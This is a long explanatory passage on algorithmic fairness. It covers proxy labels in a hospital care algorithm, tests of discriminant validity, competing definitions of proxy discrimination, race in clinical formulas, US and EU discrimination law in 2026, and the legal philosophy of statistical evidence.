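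The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) later compared two simpler models that differed only in their label, and training on health instead of cost again substantially reduced the gap.

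The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy that depends on access to care, and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than the White patients (4.3 compared with 4.9) despite being sicker. Their counts are probably too low, which would make the true gap larger than the study found. The laboratory results make the finding more convincing because a blood test doesn't depend on an earlier diagnosis, though only patients who were tested have results. Several fairly different methods converged, in Campbell and Fiske's terms.

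Need was itself a proxy for benefit. The programmes are supposed to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. The study adopts that assumption without testing it.

### Coston's test

Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the problem because they had separate data on health. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for when nobody can observe the target. The test checks whether a model's score predicts acceptable proxies for the target better than it predicts an outcome it shouldn't.

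1. The analyst chooses one or more *permissible* outcomes, each a reasonable stand-in for the target, and an *impermissible* outcome such as race. For a law school that wants to predict success, the permissible outcomes might be first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam.
2. The analyst calibrates the score separately for each outcome. Using one set of people, they fit a curve that converts the score into a probability of good grades, another that converts it into a probability of passing the bar, and another that converts it into a probability of being White. This recovers whatever information the score contains about race, even if nobody designed it to predict race.
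3. On a different set of people, the analyst computes the loss for each person and each outcome.
4. The analyst compares the losses. With one permissible outcome, a statistical test shows whether the loss on the impermissible outcome tends to be larger. With several, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank worse than chance would suggest.

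If $\tilde Y$ is the impermissible outcome and $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$ are the permissible ones, a model has the property that Coston is looking for when

$$E[L_{\tilde Y}] > E[L_{Y_j}] \quad \text{for every } j$$

where $L$ is the loss. The test starts by assuming that the model lacks this property, and the model passes only if the data are strong evidence against that assumption. This keeps the chance of passing a bad model low, usually at 5%. Nothing limits the chance of failing a good one. If the sample is small, a good model may fail because the difference in losses is too small to detect, so a failure is inconclusive. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the model still fails, reconsidering what it should predict.

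### Grades, race and the base rate

Coston applied the test to a model that used applicants' undergraduate grades and admission test scores to predict whether their first-year law-school grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender but failed badly for race, because race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of people.

Coston also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict a person's race from the model's internal representation and the model is trained to prevent this. The new model also failed for race. Both models would have passed without the separate calibration.

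These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because calibration doesn't remove the effect of how common an outcome is. In this dataset, 93% of people were White. If the score were random noise, then after calibration it would give everyone a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the loss on race would be 0.07 for every White person, while the loss on first-year grades would be 0.69 for everyone. Race would look much better predicted than grades for 93% of people, even though the score contained no information about either.

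The adversarially trained model may have failed for this reason alone, since its predictions correlated with race at only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model still looks suspicious because its AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict. An analyst could make the test fairer by measuring how much the score reduces the loss on each outcome compared with a constant guess.

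Coston's second application was to COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. Coston doesn't object to the tool's use of age, but tests whether the score does more than flag young defendants. The score's AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

The tool failed clearly for age, though here too the comparison favours the less common outcome, and fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested. It failed narrowly for race. The p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the tool lacked the property, was 0.0255, and the tool needed 0.025 or lower to pass. Coston used that threshold because running two tests raises the chance of a false pass. If Coston had tested only race, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed.

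### Who decides which outcomes are permissible

The test doesn't determine which outcomes an analyst should accept, and Coston acknowledges that even re-arrest is debatable, partly because the police are more likely to arrest members of some groups for the same conduct. A tool that predicted re-arrest perfectly would have almost no loss on that outcome, so it would pass the test against race, age or nearly anything else, even if arrests were a poor measure of crime.

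The care algorithm would probably have passed Coston's test as well, if the analyst had treated high cost as the permissible outcome and race as the impermissible one. Its fault was that it predicted cost too closely. Jacobs and Wallach note that discriminant validity doesn't require two measures to be unrelated, only that they correlate no more than the underlying quantities do. They would have expected a valid measure of need to select many Black patients, whose health was much worse on average. Coston's test checks for too strong a connection with race, but the care algorithm's connection was too weak.

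Using several permissible outcomes doesn't help if they share a bias. A model could predict spending, appointments and prescriptions much better than it predicts race and still miss the people who can't get care. Methods that estimate the accuracy of proxies from how well they agree have the same weakness.

People may also mean different things by the target, and data can't settle which meaning is right. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who counts only open attacks as aggression and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggression will convince the first that it doesn't. A hospital manager might think of need as the costs that better care could prevent, and a nurse as how ill someone is today. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable, because the programmes exist partly to save money.

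A defender of the view can accept all this and reply that validation is meant to rule out particular mistakes, not to prove a measure correct. To rule them out, developers have to write down what they mean by the target and what else should be true if they are measuring it. In the care case, it was enough to check one such prediction, that Black and White patients with the same score should be equally sick if the score measures need. I find this reply persuasive, but it supports regularly checking predictions more than it supports any single test.

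### What the view implies for the five cues

The view works better for judging a model's answer than for judging each cue separately. Suppose, for simplicity, that a patient's spending equals need plus access, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A patient with a need of 8 and access of 2 has the same spending as one with a need of 2 and access of 8. If another cue measures access exactly, the model can subtract it from spending and recover need, even though that cue alone carries no information about need. A rule that every cue must measure the target would exclude the access cue. Psychologists call such a cue a *suppressor variable*, and Cronbach and Meehl accept that it can make a test more valid.

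Chronic illnesses are the most defensible measure of need among the five cues, because they cover much of what doctors mean by need and laboratory results can confirm many of them. Blood pressure is a valid measure of one small part of need, so the model may use it alongside other cues but shouldn't treat a normal reading as a sign of good overall health.

Past spending measures both need and access. Under this view, the model may use it only if other information in the record lets the model separate the two, or if an audit shows that the final scores track need equally well for people with good and poor access. The model may not use the X-ray marker, because it measures which hospital took the picture rather than need.

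Postcode mostly measures income and access, so the model shouldn't treat it as a measure of need. It could still serve as a suppressor that corrects spending for poor access. To fit that correction, the developers would need an independent measure of need for at least a sample of patients.

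## The view that some accurate cues are unfair to use

On a fifth view, a model may not rely on a cue that is unfair to use, however well it predicts. American insurers, for example, used to discriminate against victims of domestic violence because victims were more likely to die, get hurt or have their property damaged. Many states banned the practice even though the cue was accurate. The clearest cases are *protected attributes*, traits such as race or sex that law or ethics restricts using in decisions. Many other cues reveal these traits, and it is harder to say what to do about them.

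Developers can't solve the problem by deleting the protected attribute from the model's input. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a name on a CV can reveal someone's gender, and so can a browsing history, even if no single page in it would. The debate is therefore about which remaining cues count as stand-ins for the attribute, and there are several competing definitions.

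### A postcode that stands in for group

Suppose 30% of people in group A and 10% of people in group B have a high need for care. Two districts have equal populations, and group A makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south. Within each group, where people live makes no difference to their need. The rate of high need is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% in the north and 14% in the south. A model given only postcodes will rate northerners as almost twice as likely to have a high need. But if a patient's group is already known, the postcode adds no information about their need.

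Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define *proxy discrimination* as a form of *disparate impact*. A seemingly neutral practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Such a practice is also proxy discrimination if it is useful at least partly because of its link to the protected trait.

Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for Black Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. The model discriminates by proxy based on genes, because membership would probably stop predicting claims once the insurer controlled for genetic risk. It probably doesn't discriminate by proxy based on race, even if Black customers pay more, because membership would predict claims equally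 well after controlling for race.

Most real postcodes are less clear-cut. Suppose the north also has dirty air, which adds 10 percentage points to the rate of high need in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole district |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, clean air | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| North, dirty air | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| South | 30% | 10% | 14% |

With dirty air, postcode predicts need within each group and also stands in for group. Prince and Schwarcz would still call its use proxy discrimination if it harmed a protected group, because it is useful partly because of its link to group. The US Federal Reserve has a narrower definition. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), that definition counts a cue as a proxy only if it predicts the target solely because of its link to the group. Postcode would meet that definition only with clean air.

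Developers can also keep the legitimate part of a cue and remove the rest. Prince and Schwarcz recommend a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. Developers train the model with group as an input, so that the weight on postcode reflects only what it predicts within groups. When they use the model, they enter the population average for group in place of each person's own. Everyone then gets an estimate of 20% in the clean-air case, while in the dirty-air case northerners get 30% and southerners 20%, a difference equal to the 10 points that the air adds.

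The part this removes has a causal interpretation. Plecko and Bareinboim, in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, compare how common an outcome is among people who have some feature with how common it would be if everyone had it. In the dirty-air example, 36% of northerners have high need, but if the whole population moved north, the figure would be 30%. The other 6 points arise because group affects both where people live and how much care they need. When there are several such confounders, the method divides the difference among them.

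### Why the group predicts the target

More data can reduce some kinds of proxy discrimination and worsen others. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish these cases by why the protected trait predicts the outcome. A gene can cause the outcome directly, as the Huntington's disease variant does in almost everyone who has it. If an insurer can't use genetic tests, its model will use substitutes such as family history or visits to a support group's website, and more data will only improve them.

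Sometimes the trait stands in for something that nobody can measure well. Young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and insurers have had little direct information about how carefully people drive. A device that records sudden braking could make sex less useful to the model. In other cases the missing information is easy to get. An employer might have a legitimate reason to want tall workers but not record applicants' heights, so its model infers their sex from what they watch on Netflix and uses it as a proxy for height. Recording height would remove the reason to infer sex.

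### Looking inside the model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use without referring to the target at all. They break a model's program into parts and look for one that is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and able to change the output. They illustrate this with banks that decide on home loans:

- One bank uses race directly.
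- Another uses postcodes to separate white areas from Black ones.
- A bank that picks a mixture of white and Black areas uses postcodes but doesn't use race, because its selection isn't associated with race.
- A bank that favours white areas hides this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan, until race and its offers no longer correlate.

An auditor who saw only the decisions of the last two banks would find no link to race at either, but the last bank's program includes a step that sorts applicants by the racial make-up of their area. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four desirable properties, such as giving the same verdict when a program replaces race with a perfect predictor of race. Their definition therefore depends on how the program is written, and their software needs access to the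 code.

They measure the association between a part's result $X$ and the protected attribute $Z$ by

$$d(X, Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X, Z)}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $d$ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect proxy. For the two districts, $d$ is 0.16. Influence is how often the output changes when the part's result is replaced with the result for a randomly chosen person. If the model flags every northerner, the swap changes half of its answers. Whether that counts as proxy use depends on thresholds that someone has to choose.

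Neither number involves need, so both stay the same whether the air is clean or dirty. This makes the measure useful when nobody observes the target, but it can't distinguish a postcode that reflects pollution from one that only reflects group. Datta and colleagues let human judges decide whether a proxy is acceptable, and they may accept one that serves a legitimate business need.

Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, also proposes a test that needs no labels. It looks for any range of a cue's values in which members of a group are unusually concentrated, since a model can use a single revealing value even if the cue reveals little on average. The odds that a random person belongs to group A are 1 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 in the north, so living in the north multiplies the odds by 4. Sharma sets the same threshold for this multiple for every group. A rule that flagged a range only when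 95% of the people in it belonged to the group would require a multiple of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so it would rarely flag proxies for small minorities.

### Proxy variables and resolving variables

A cue can carry the influence of a protected attribute in a way that most people accept. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they had applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, their rate was slightly higher than men's. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department choice a *resolving variable* if one accepts gender affecting admission through it. A *proxy variable*, such as a name, is one through which the attribute should have no influence.

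A sceptic treats every causal path from the attribute to the prediction as discrimination unless it passes through a resolving variable, while someone more benevolent allows every path that doesn't pass through a proxy. They will disagree about any cue that nobody has classified as either, which could be most of the cues in a hospital record.

For proxies, Kilbertus and colleagues state the requirement in terms of intervention. If $R$ is the prediction and $P$ is the proxy, then for any two values $p$ and $p'$,

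$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p'))$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone forces the proxy to take that value, and that anything the proxy affects changes as a result. Deleting the proxy may not be enough to meet this requirement. Suppose clinics in the north charge \$500 a year more for the same care. A model that uses spending but not postcode will overestimate northerners' need. To correct for this, the model needs their postcode so that it can subtract the extra \$500 from their spending.

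Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that one generally can't tell from data alone whether a predictor discriminates in the sceptic's sense. Two causal diagrams can produce identical data even if the attribute acts only through a resolving variable in one and by another route in the other.

### If the same person had belonged to another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to one person at a time. A prediction $\hat Y$ is *counterfactually fair* if a person with cues $x$ and group $g$ would have had the same chance of each prediction in a world where their group was $g'$:

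$$P(\hat Y_{G \leftarrow g} = y \mid X = x, G = g) = P(\hat Y_{G \leftarrow g'} = y \mid X = x, G = g)$$

As with counterfactual invariance, changing a person's group also changes whatever the group affects. If that includes where people live, a model that relies on postcode will usually fail the test, whether or not the air there is dirty.

Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show that leaving race out of a model can make it unfair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 1 if they belong to that race, and suppose the races are equally common and aggression has a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of aggression from liking for red alone gives it a weight of 0.8, so members of that race score 0.8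 higher on average despite being no more aggressive. A model that also uses race can subtract the 1 and recover aggression exactly, which removes the difference in average scores.

Counterfactual fairness is a demanding standard when group membership affects nearly everything. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) shows that an algorithm that meets it must give each group the same rate of positive decisions, and that any algorithm with equal rates needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B actually need calls, equal rates mean offering calls to a much smaller share of the people who need them in group A than in group B.

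*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) relaxes the requirement of counterfactual fairness by separating the fair routes through which a trait such as race can affect a decision from the unfair ones. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), race affects educational opportunities, which affect both applicants' preparation for college and their admissions test scores. An admissions committee might accept the influence that runs through preparation but reject the part of the test score that comes from access to coaching. The committee sees only the final score, so it needs a causal model to separate the two.

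Anyone using such a model also has to specify what it means to change someone's race. Researchers can change the name on a job application and measure how employers respond, but this changes only the race an employer perceives, so they learn little about how the applicant's health or schooling would have differed if the applicant had been of another race.

### A gap that the label creates

Anyone who applies Prince and Schwarcz's check needs to know who has high need. If the only label is a large medical bill, the 30% and 10% may partly or entirely reflect unequal access to care. Suppose everyone with high need in group A gets treatment and a large bill, but only some of those in group B do. With clean air, each row below would produce the same labels.

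| True need, A / B | Share of B's need that leads to a large bill | True need in north | True need in south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 10% | All | 26% | 14% |
| 30% / 30% | One third | 30% | 30% |
| 30% / 50% | One fifth | 34% | 46% |

A model trained on bills estimates 26% and 14% in all three cases. Its estimates show a false difference between the districts in the middle row and rank them the wrong way round in the bottom row. Pope and Sydnor's method gives everyone 20%, which removes the false difference in the middle row but doesn't give the south the higher estimate it should have in the bottom row. Prince and Schwarcz cite a warning from other researchers that the method may be unsuitable when bias causes the disparity.

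The care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a label of this kind. Kusner and colleagues describe another in policing. A city predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so segregated housing makes the arrest rates of racial groups differ even if the groups break the law equally often. Making the model equally accurate at predicting arrests in every group wouldn't correct this.

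### What removing a cue can cost

Removing a proxy may hurt the disadvantaged group. Suppose the labels in the clean-air example are accurate, and that 150 people in group A and 50 in group B have high need, out of 1,000 people in total. The hospital can make regular calls to 500 of the 1,000. If it calls everyone in the north, it reaches 120 of the 150 high-need people in group A and 10 of the 50 in group B. If it stops using postcode and has no other cue, it has to choose at random and reaches about 75 and 25. It then helps fewer high-need people overall, and the loss falls on group A, which has more need.

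A definition based only on correlation can't show whom a cue harms. In the hospital, the sick members of group B in the south have the strongest complaint about the use of postcode. If the model instead predicted loan defaults and a high score meant a refusal, the same cue could harm group A.

Nilforoshan and colleagues make a more general objection, using college admissions as their example. For nearly every distribution of applicants, people who want both more graduates and a more diverse class would prefer some unconstrained policy to one that satisfies one of the common causal definitions of fairness. Under one prominent definition, the college must admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications.

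The theorem is a strong argument against using these definitions as automatic constraints. It has less force against someone who thinks certain uses of race are wrong whatever their results, because it doesn't cover that person's preferences. The better policies may also have to consider race directly, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against Harvard for doing so.

Another objection is that almost every useful cue correlates with some protected attribute. Datta and colleagues note that with enough features one can predict any protected class, so banning every feature that helps predict one would rule out most machine-learning models. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet American lenders are allowed to use them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who conclude that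 the only sure way to avoid systematic disadvantage is to make all decisions less accurate.

Sharma proposes adjusting a cue rather than keeping it unchanged or deleting it. A long credit history suggests that a borrower is reliable, but also that they are old. Capping the recorded length would hide which borrowers are oldest while still separating short histories from medium ones. Sharma's method learns such adjustments automatically, and on synthetic and public data, using the adjusted cues gave better predictions than leaving the cues out. However, the method examines one cue at a time, and a combination of cues that each look harmless can still reveal which group a person belongs to.

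When the target is hidden, developers can measure the lost accuracy only against the label. In the middle row of the table above, giving both districts the same score lowers accuracy on bills but not on need.

### Race in clinical formulas

Manski would keep race in clinical formulas where it improves predictions, but many doctors disagree. The best-known case is kidney function, which doctors usually estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used 2009 equation (CKD-EPI) multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, who had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function.

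The multiplier could delay treatment. In the United States, patients start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but if the patient was Black, the equation raised that to 20.9. Critics also objected that race is a crude proxy for whatever makes creatinine differ, and that using it produces wrong estimates for many individuals.

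In 2021 the researchers who developed the equation published a replacement that doesn't use race. They could check how the change affected accuracy because kidney function isn't strictly a hidden target. Doctors can measure it by tracking how fast the body clears an injected substance. The new creatinine equation somewhat underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, improved accuracy and reduced the difference between groups. This fits Prince and Schwarcz's account of traits that stand in for something unmeasured, since a more direct measurement reduced the need for race.

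The dispute may matter less for formulas used in diabetes screening and childhood urinary infections, where studies by Coots and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues found that using race made little difference to patients' expected benefit. The dispute is harder to resolve for a target such as need, because need has no equivalent of the kidney test.

### American and European law in December 2026

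American law distinguishes disparate impact from *disparate treatment*, which means basing a decision on a protected attribute. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with how well people did the jobs. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that the business needs it, but may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would work.

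Federal agencies are now abandoning the disparate-impact doctrine. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump directed them to give its enforcement low priority and to eliminate it where they legally could. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed it from the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026 (*CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley). The Bureau reasoned that discrimination "on the basis of" a trait doesn't refer to an action's effects (KPMG, *CFPB Final Rules*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

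Lenders can still be liable under the doctrine through the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Opponents have also sued the CFPB. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a case in the District of Columbia. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on 29 October, which Rouzer (2026) announced for the plaintiffs' side in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading.

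The change makes the definition of a proxy more important. A lender that deliberately uses postcodes to exclude Black applicants still breaks the law. But a lender may train a model only to predict defaults and never learn that postcodes are standing in for race. Prince and Schwarcz classify such unintentional cases as a form of disparate impact, which the Bureau no longer recognises in credit. Sharma describes the use of proxies as disparate treatment, which remains illegal. The law article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could cap a variable's proxy power.

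European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and the European Union still recognizes both. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of an electricity company that finds from its data that 5% of the people in some category leave large unpaid bills, then demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in the category. If the category consists largely of one ethnic group, this can be indirect discrimination even if it is unintentional. The company can justify the practice only if it has a legitimate aim and the deposit is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The EU's AI Act (2024) also requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

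### Audits that infer race

To check for any of these problems, an auditor usually has to know which group each person belongs to. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that the usual fairness measures don't apply directly to incomplete demographic data. American mortgage lenders generally have to report applicants' race, but other lenders rarely record it, and European data-protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity.

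Auditors in lending often infer race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the applicant belongs to each group. This estimate is also a proxy, and it is based partly on the same cue that the auditor may be investigating.

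Suppose an auditor of the two districts has only postcodes, and so counts each northerner as 80% a member of group A and each southerner as 20%. If a model flags everyone in the north, the auditor correctly finds that it flags 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If the model instead identifies group membership from another cue, such as language, and flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B, it flags 80% of northerners and 20% of southerners. The auditor then estimates that it flags 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 36 percentage points when the true gap is 100.

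Sharma points out that imprecise estimates of race pull the share of group members in any range of a cue towards the population average, so real proxies can fall below the threshold. Using surnames improves the estimates, but some of this shrinkage remains. Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold by the expected shrinkage, which works if the estimates are right on average for the people in the audit. Checking that requires knowing the actual race of some of them.

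### Verdicts on the hospital's cues

Chronic illnesses and blood pressure are fair to use under most of these definitions. Chronic illness may be more common and blood pressure higher in a disadvantaged group, but both should predict need within every group, and most people would accept them as resolving variables. Strict counterfactual fairness would exclude them if the stress or poverty that comes with belonging to a group makes people ill. A hospital that followed this standard would have to ignore illnesses that discrimination had helped to cause, which seems a good reason to reject it for medical care.

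Past spending is like the red car in that, if one group has worse access to care, a model without data on group or access will underestimate that group's need. Fairness and construct validity therefore require the same correction for access. The X-ray marker is unfair as well as unreliable if the hospitals serve different groups, because it then acts as a proxy for group, much as the postcode does.

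If postcode predicts need only because it correlates with group membership, the model shouldn't use it to deny anyone care. If postcode also reflects air pollution, the hospital could use Pope and Sydnor's method to keep that part of its predictive value, or do better by recording pollution directly. Both options require a label that captures need equally well in each group. If the only label is next year's spending, the hospital can't tell whether postcode is a proxy for need, group membership or access to a doctor.

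## Whether group statistics justify a conclusion about one person

A postcode can show how common high need is in a patient's district. Lawyers and philosophers have debated for decades, mostly with examples about courts, whether group statistics like this justify any conclusion about one member of the group. The problem doesn't depend on legal definitions of discrimination, because it arises even for a group of strangers, such as the crowd at a rodeo.

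### The gatecrashers

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo where 499 people paid for admission but 1,000 are in the seats. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can show whether a particular spectator paid or climbed the fence. The probability that any given spectator didn't pay is 0.501. A civil claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers could apparently win against anyone in the stands.

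The puzzle remains when the figures are more lopsided. Suppose only two of 100 spectators paid, and the organisers sue one of the 100, John. The probability that he didn't pay is 98%, yet most people think a court shouldn't hold him liable on that figure alone. If it did, the organisers could win the same case against all 100, including the two who paid. But if a witness who is right 70% of the time testified that she saw John climb the fence, a court could well find him liable, even though the risk of a mistake seems much higher.

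*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that real cases start from a specific act, not from a person who may have done something. But courts have also faced the puzzle in cases that start from a specific act. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith describes a case from Massachusetts, where a bus forced a driver into a parked car in 1941. She sued the only bus company with a route on that street, and the state's highest court ruled that "mathematical chances" in her favour weren't enough.

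### A causal connection to the fact

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that group statistics lack an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. In her main example, a cab causes a crash in a town where six out of ten cabs belong to a company called Red Cab. The company's share of the town's cabs has no such connection to the crash, but other evidence could. A witness's report that the cab looked red would be an effect of its being red. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would help explain why one of them crashed. If someone who seemed drunk crashed a red cab four blocks away soon afterwards, his drunkenness could explain both accidents.

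In the rodeo case, John's climbing the fence would explain the witness's testimony, but the other gatecrashers didn't cause him to climb, and he didn't cause them to. Thomson says that if the court relies on the 98% and is right, it is right by luck. Her objection still allows some statistical evidence. An applicant who alleges racial discrimination can point to the make-up of an employer's workforce, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the make-up and the rejection.

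Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, replies that a person's own act does affect the statistic. Had John paid, 97 of the 100 spectators would have been gatecrashers instead of 98. But Thomson requires the causal link to involve something that distinguishes the defendant from the other candidates, and the count would have fallen by one whichever gatecrasher had paid. The case of a lying witness is harder for Thomson to answer. If the witness never saw John, his climbing didn't cause her testimony, but Smith points out that a court with no reason to doubt her may still rely on it. Thomson could reply that a civil court needs only to find that the causal link more likely than not exists.

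### Sensitivity

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose a court finds that John gatecrashed an event because almost everyone around him did. Had John paid, almost everyone around him would still have been a gatecrasher, and the court would still have found against him. But a witness who said she saw him climb in would probably not have said so if he had paid.

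The same contrast appears outside the law. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket doesn't know from the odds that it has lost, but does know after reading the winning number in a newspaper, even if misprints make the chance of error just as high. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, whereas the odds would have been the same.

Enoch and colleagues argue that courts shouldn't sacrifice accuracy to obtain knowledge, because anyone choosing a legal system for their own children should prefer the one that convicts fewer innocent people. They distrust statistical evidence because it can weaken the incentive to obey the law. If John knows that the court will hold him liable for how the crowd behaved, whether or not he pays, he may as well climb the fence. Chiao replies that this effect may be small, because many people don't know how courts use evidence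 and have moral reasons to obey the law anyway.

Smith objects that sensitivity sorts the cases wrongly. A witness with a grudge might have accused John even if he had paid. Her testimony is then insensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can reasonably accept it. Conversely, John may have climbed the fence on impulse. If he hadn't, he would have gone home rather than into the stands, and the organisers would have had no statistic to use against him. The 98% is then sensitive to his guilt, but it seems no better as a basis for a verdict. The court also can't tell which version of the story is true without first deciding what John did.

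Enoch and colleagues reply to the first kind of case that only bad testimony can be insensitive, but this doesn't help with the impulsive gatecrasher. Sensitivity also conflicts with Thomson's account in the case of the drunken party, which would have taken place even if the cab had been green.

### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith proposes a test that a court can apply without knowing what John did. Evidence gives *normic support* to a conclusion if, given that evidence, the conclusion would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If John paid but a witness says he climbed, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied, the light was bad, or she mistook him for someone else. If John paid and 98 others didn't, no such explanation is needed, because he was simply one of the two people who paid.

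This matches most people's reactions to the rodeo case, and it gives the same answer for the impulsive gatecrasher as for any other. Smith adds it to the probability threshold rather than replacing the threshold, because a witness's error could need an explanation and still be quite likely if she could go wrong in many ways.

The test gives courts no reason to adopt it. As Enoch and colleagues point out, a mistake harms an innocent person just as much whether or not it needs an explanation. Smith acknowledges that their account is more complete in this respect.

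### When a mistake would wrong someone

*Moral encroachment* is the view that whether a belief is justified can depend on how morally bad it would be to be wrong. Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* applies a version of this view to *accepting* a claim, which means taking it for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. Statistics alone justify acceptance only if the remaining doubt makes no difference to which action is best.

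Suppose that making a gatecrasher pay has a value of 1, making an honest spectator pay twice has a value of −100, and leaving John alone has a value of 0. If there is a 98% chance that John is a gatecrasher, the expected value of holding him liable is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, so the court should leave him alone. Certainty of his guilt would reverse that decision, so the court may not ignore the 2% doubt. If making an honest spectator pay twice had a value of −10 instead, the expected value would be 0.78 and the court could accept that he climbed.

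The stakes alone can't explain why the witness is good enough, since a 70% chance of guilt gives a worse result at either level of stakes. Bolinger therefore allows that a stronger kind of evidence, such as testimony, can directly justify dismissing the doubt, but leaves open whether sensitivity, normic support or something similar makes it stronger. Moral encroachment therefore needs one of the other accounts to explain why such evidence is stronger.

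Bolinger discusses a real case in which the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a club where all the other Black men present were uniformed attendants. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The mistake did little harm on its own, but many people draw the same inference from race, so the same people are harmed again and again. This repetition helps explain why racial generalisations are objectionable. Rima Basu goes further, arguing that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about.

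The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge, and that moral considerations affect what a court must rule out. A Jotwell review of her work suggests that a standard based on moral stakes would forbid convicting gatecrashers on statistics but might let a court hold a company liable because of its market share, since less is at stake.

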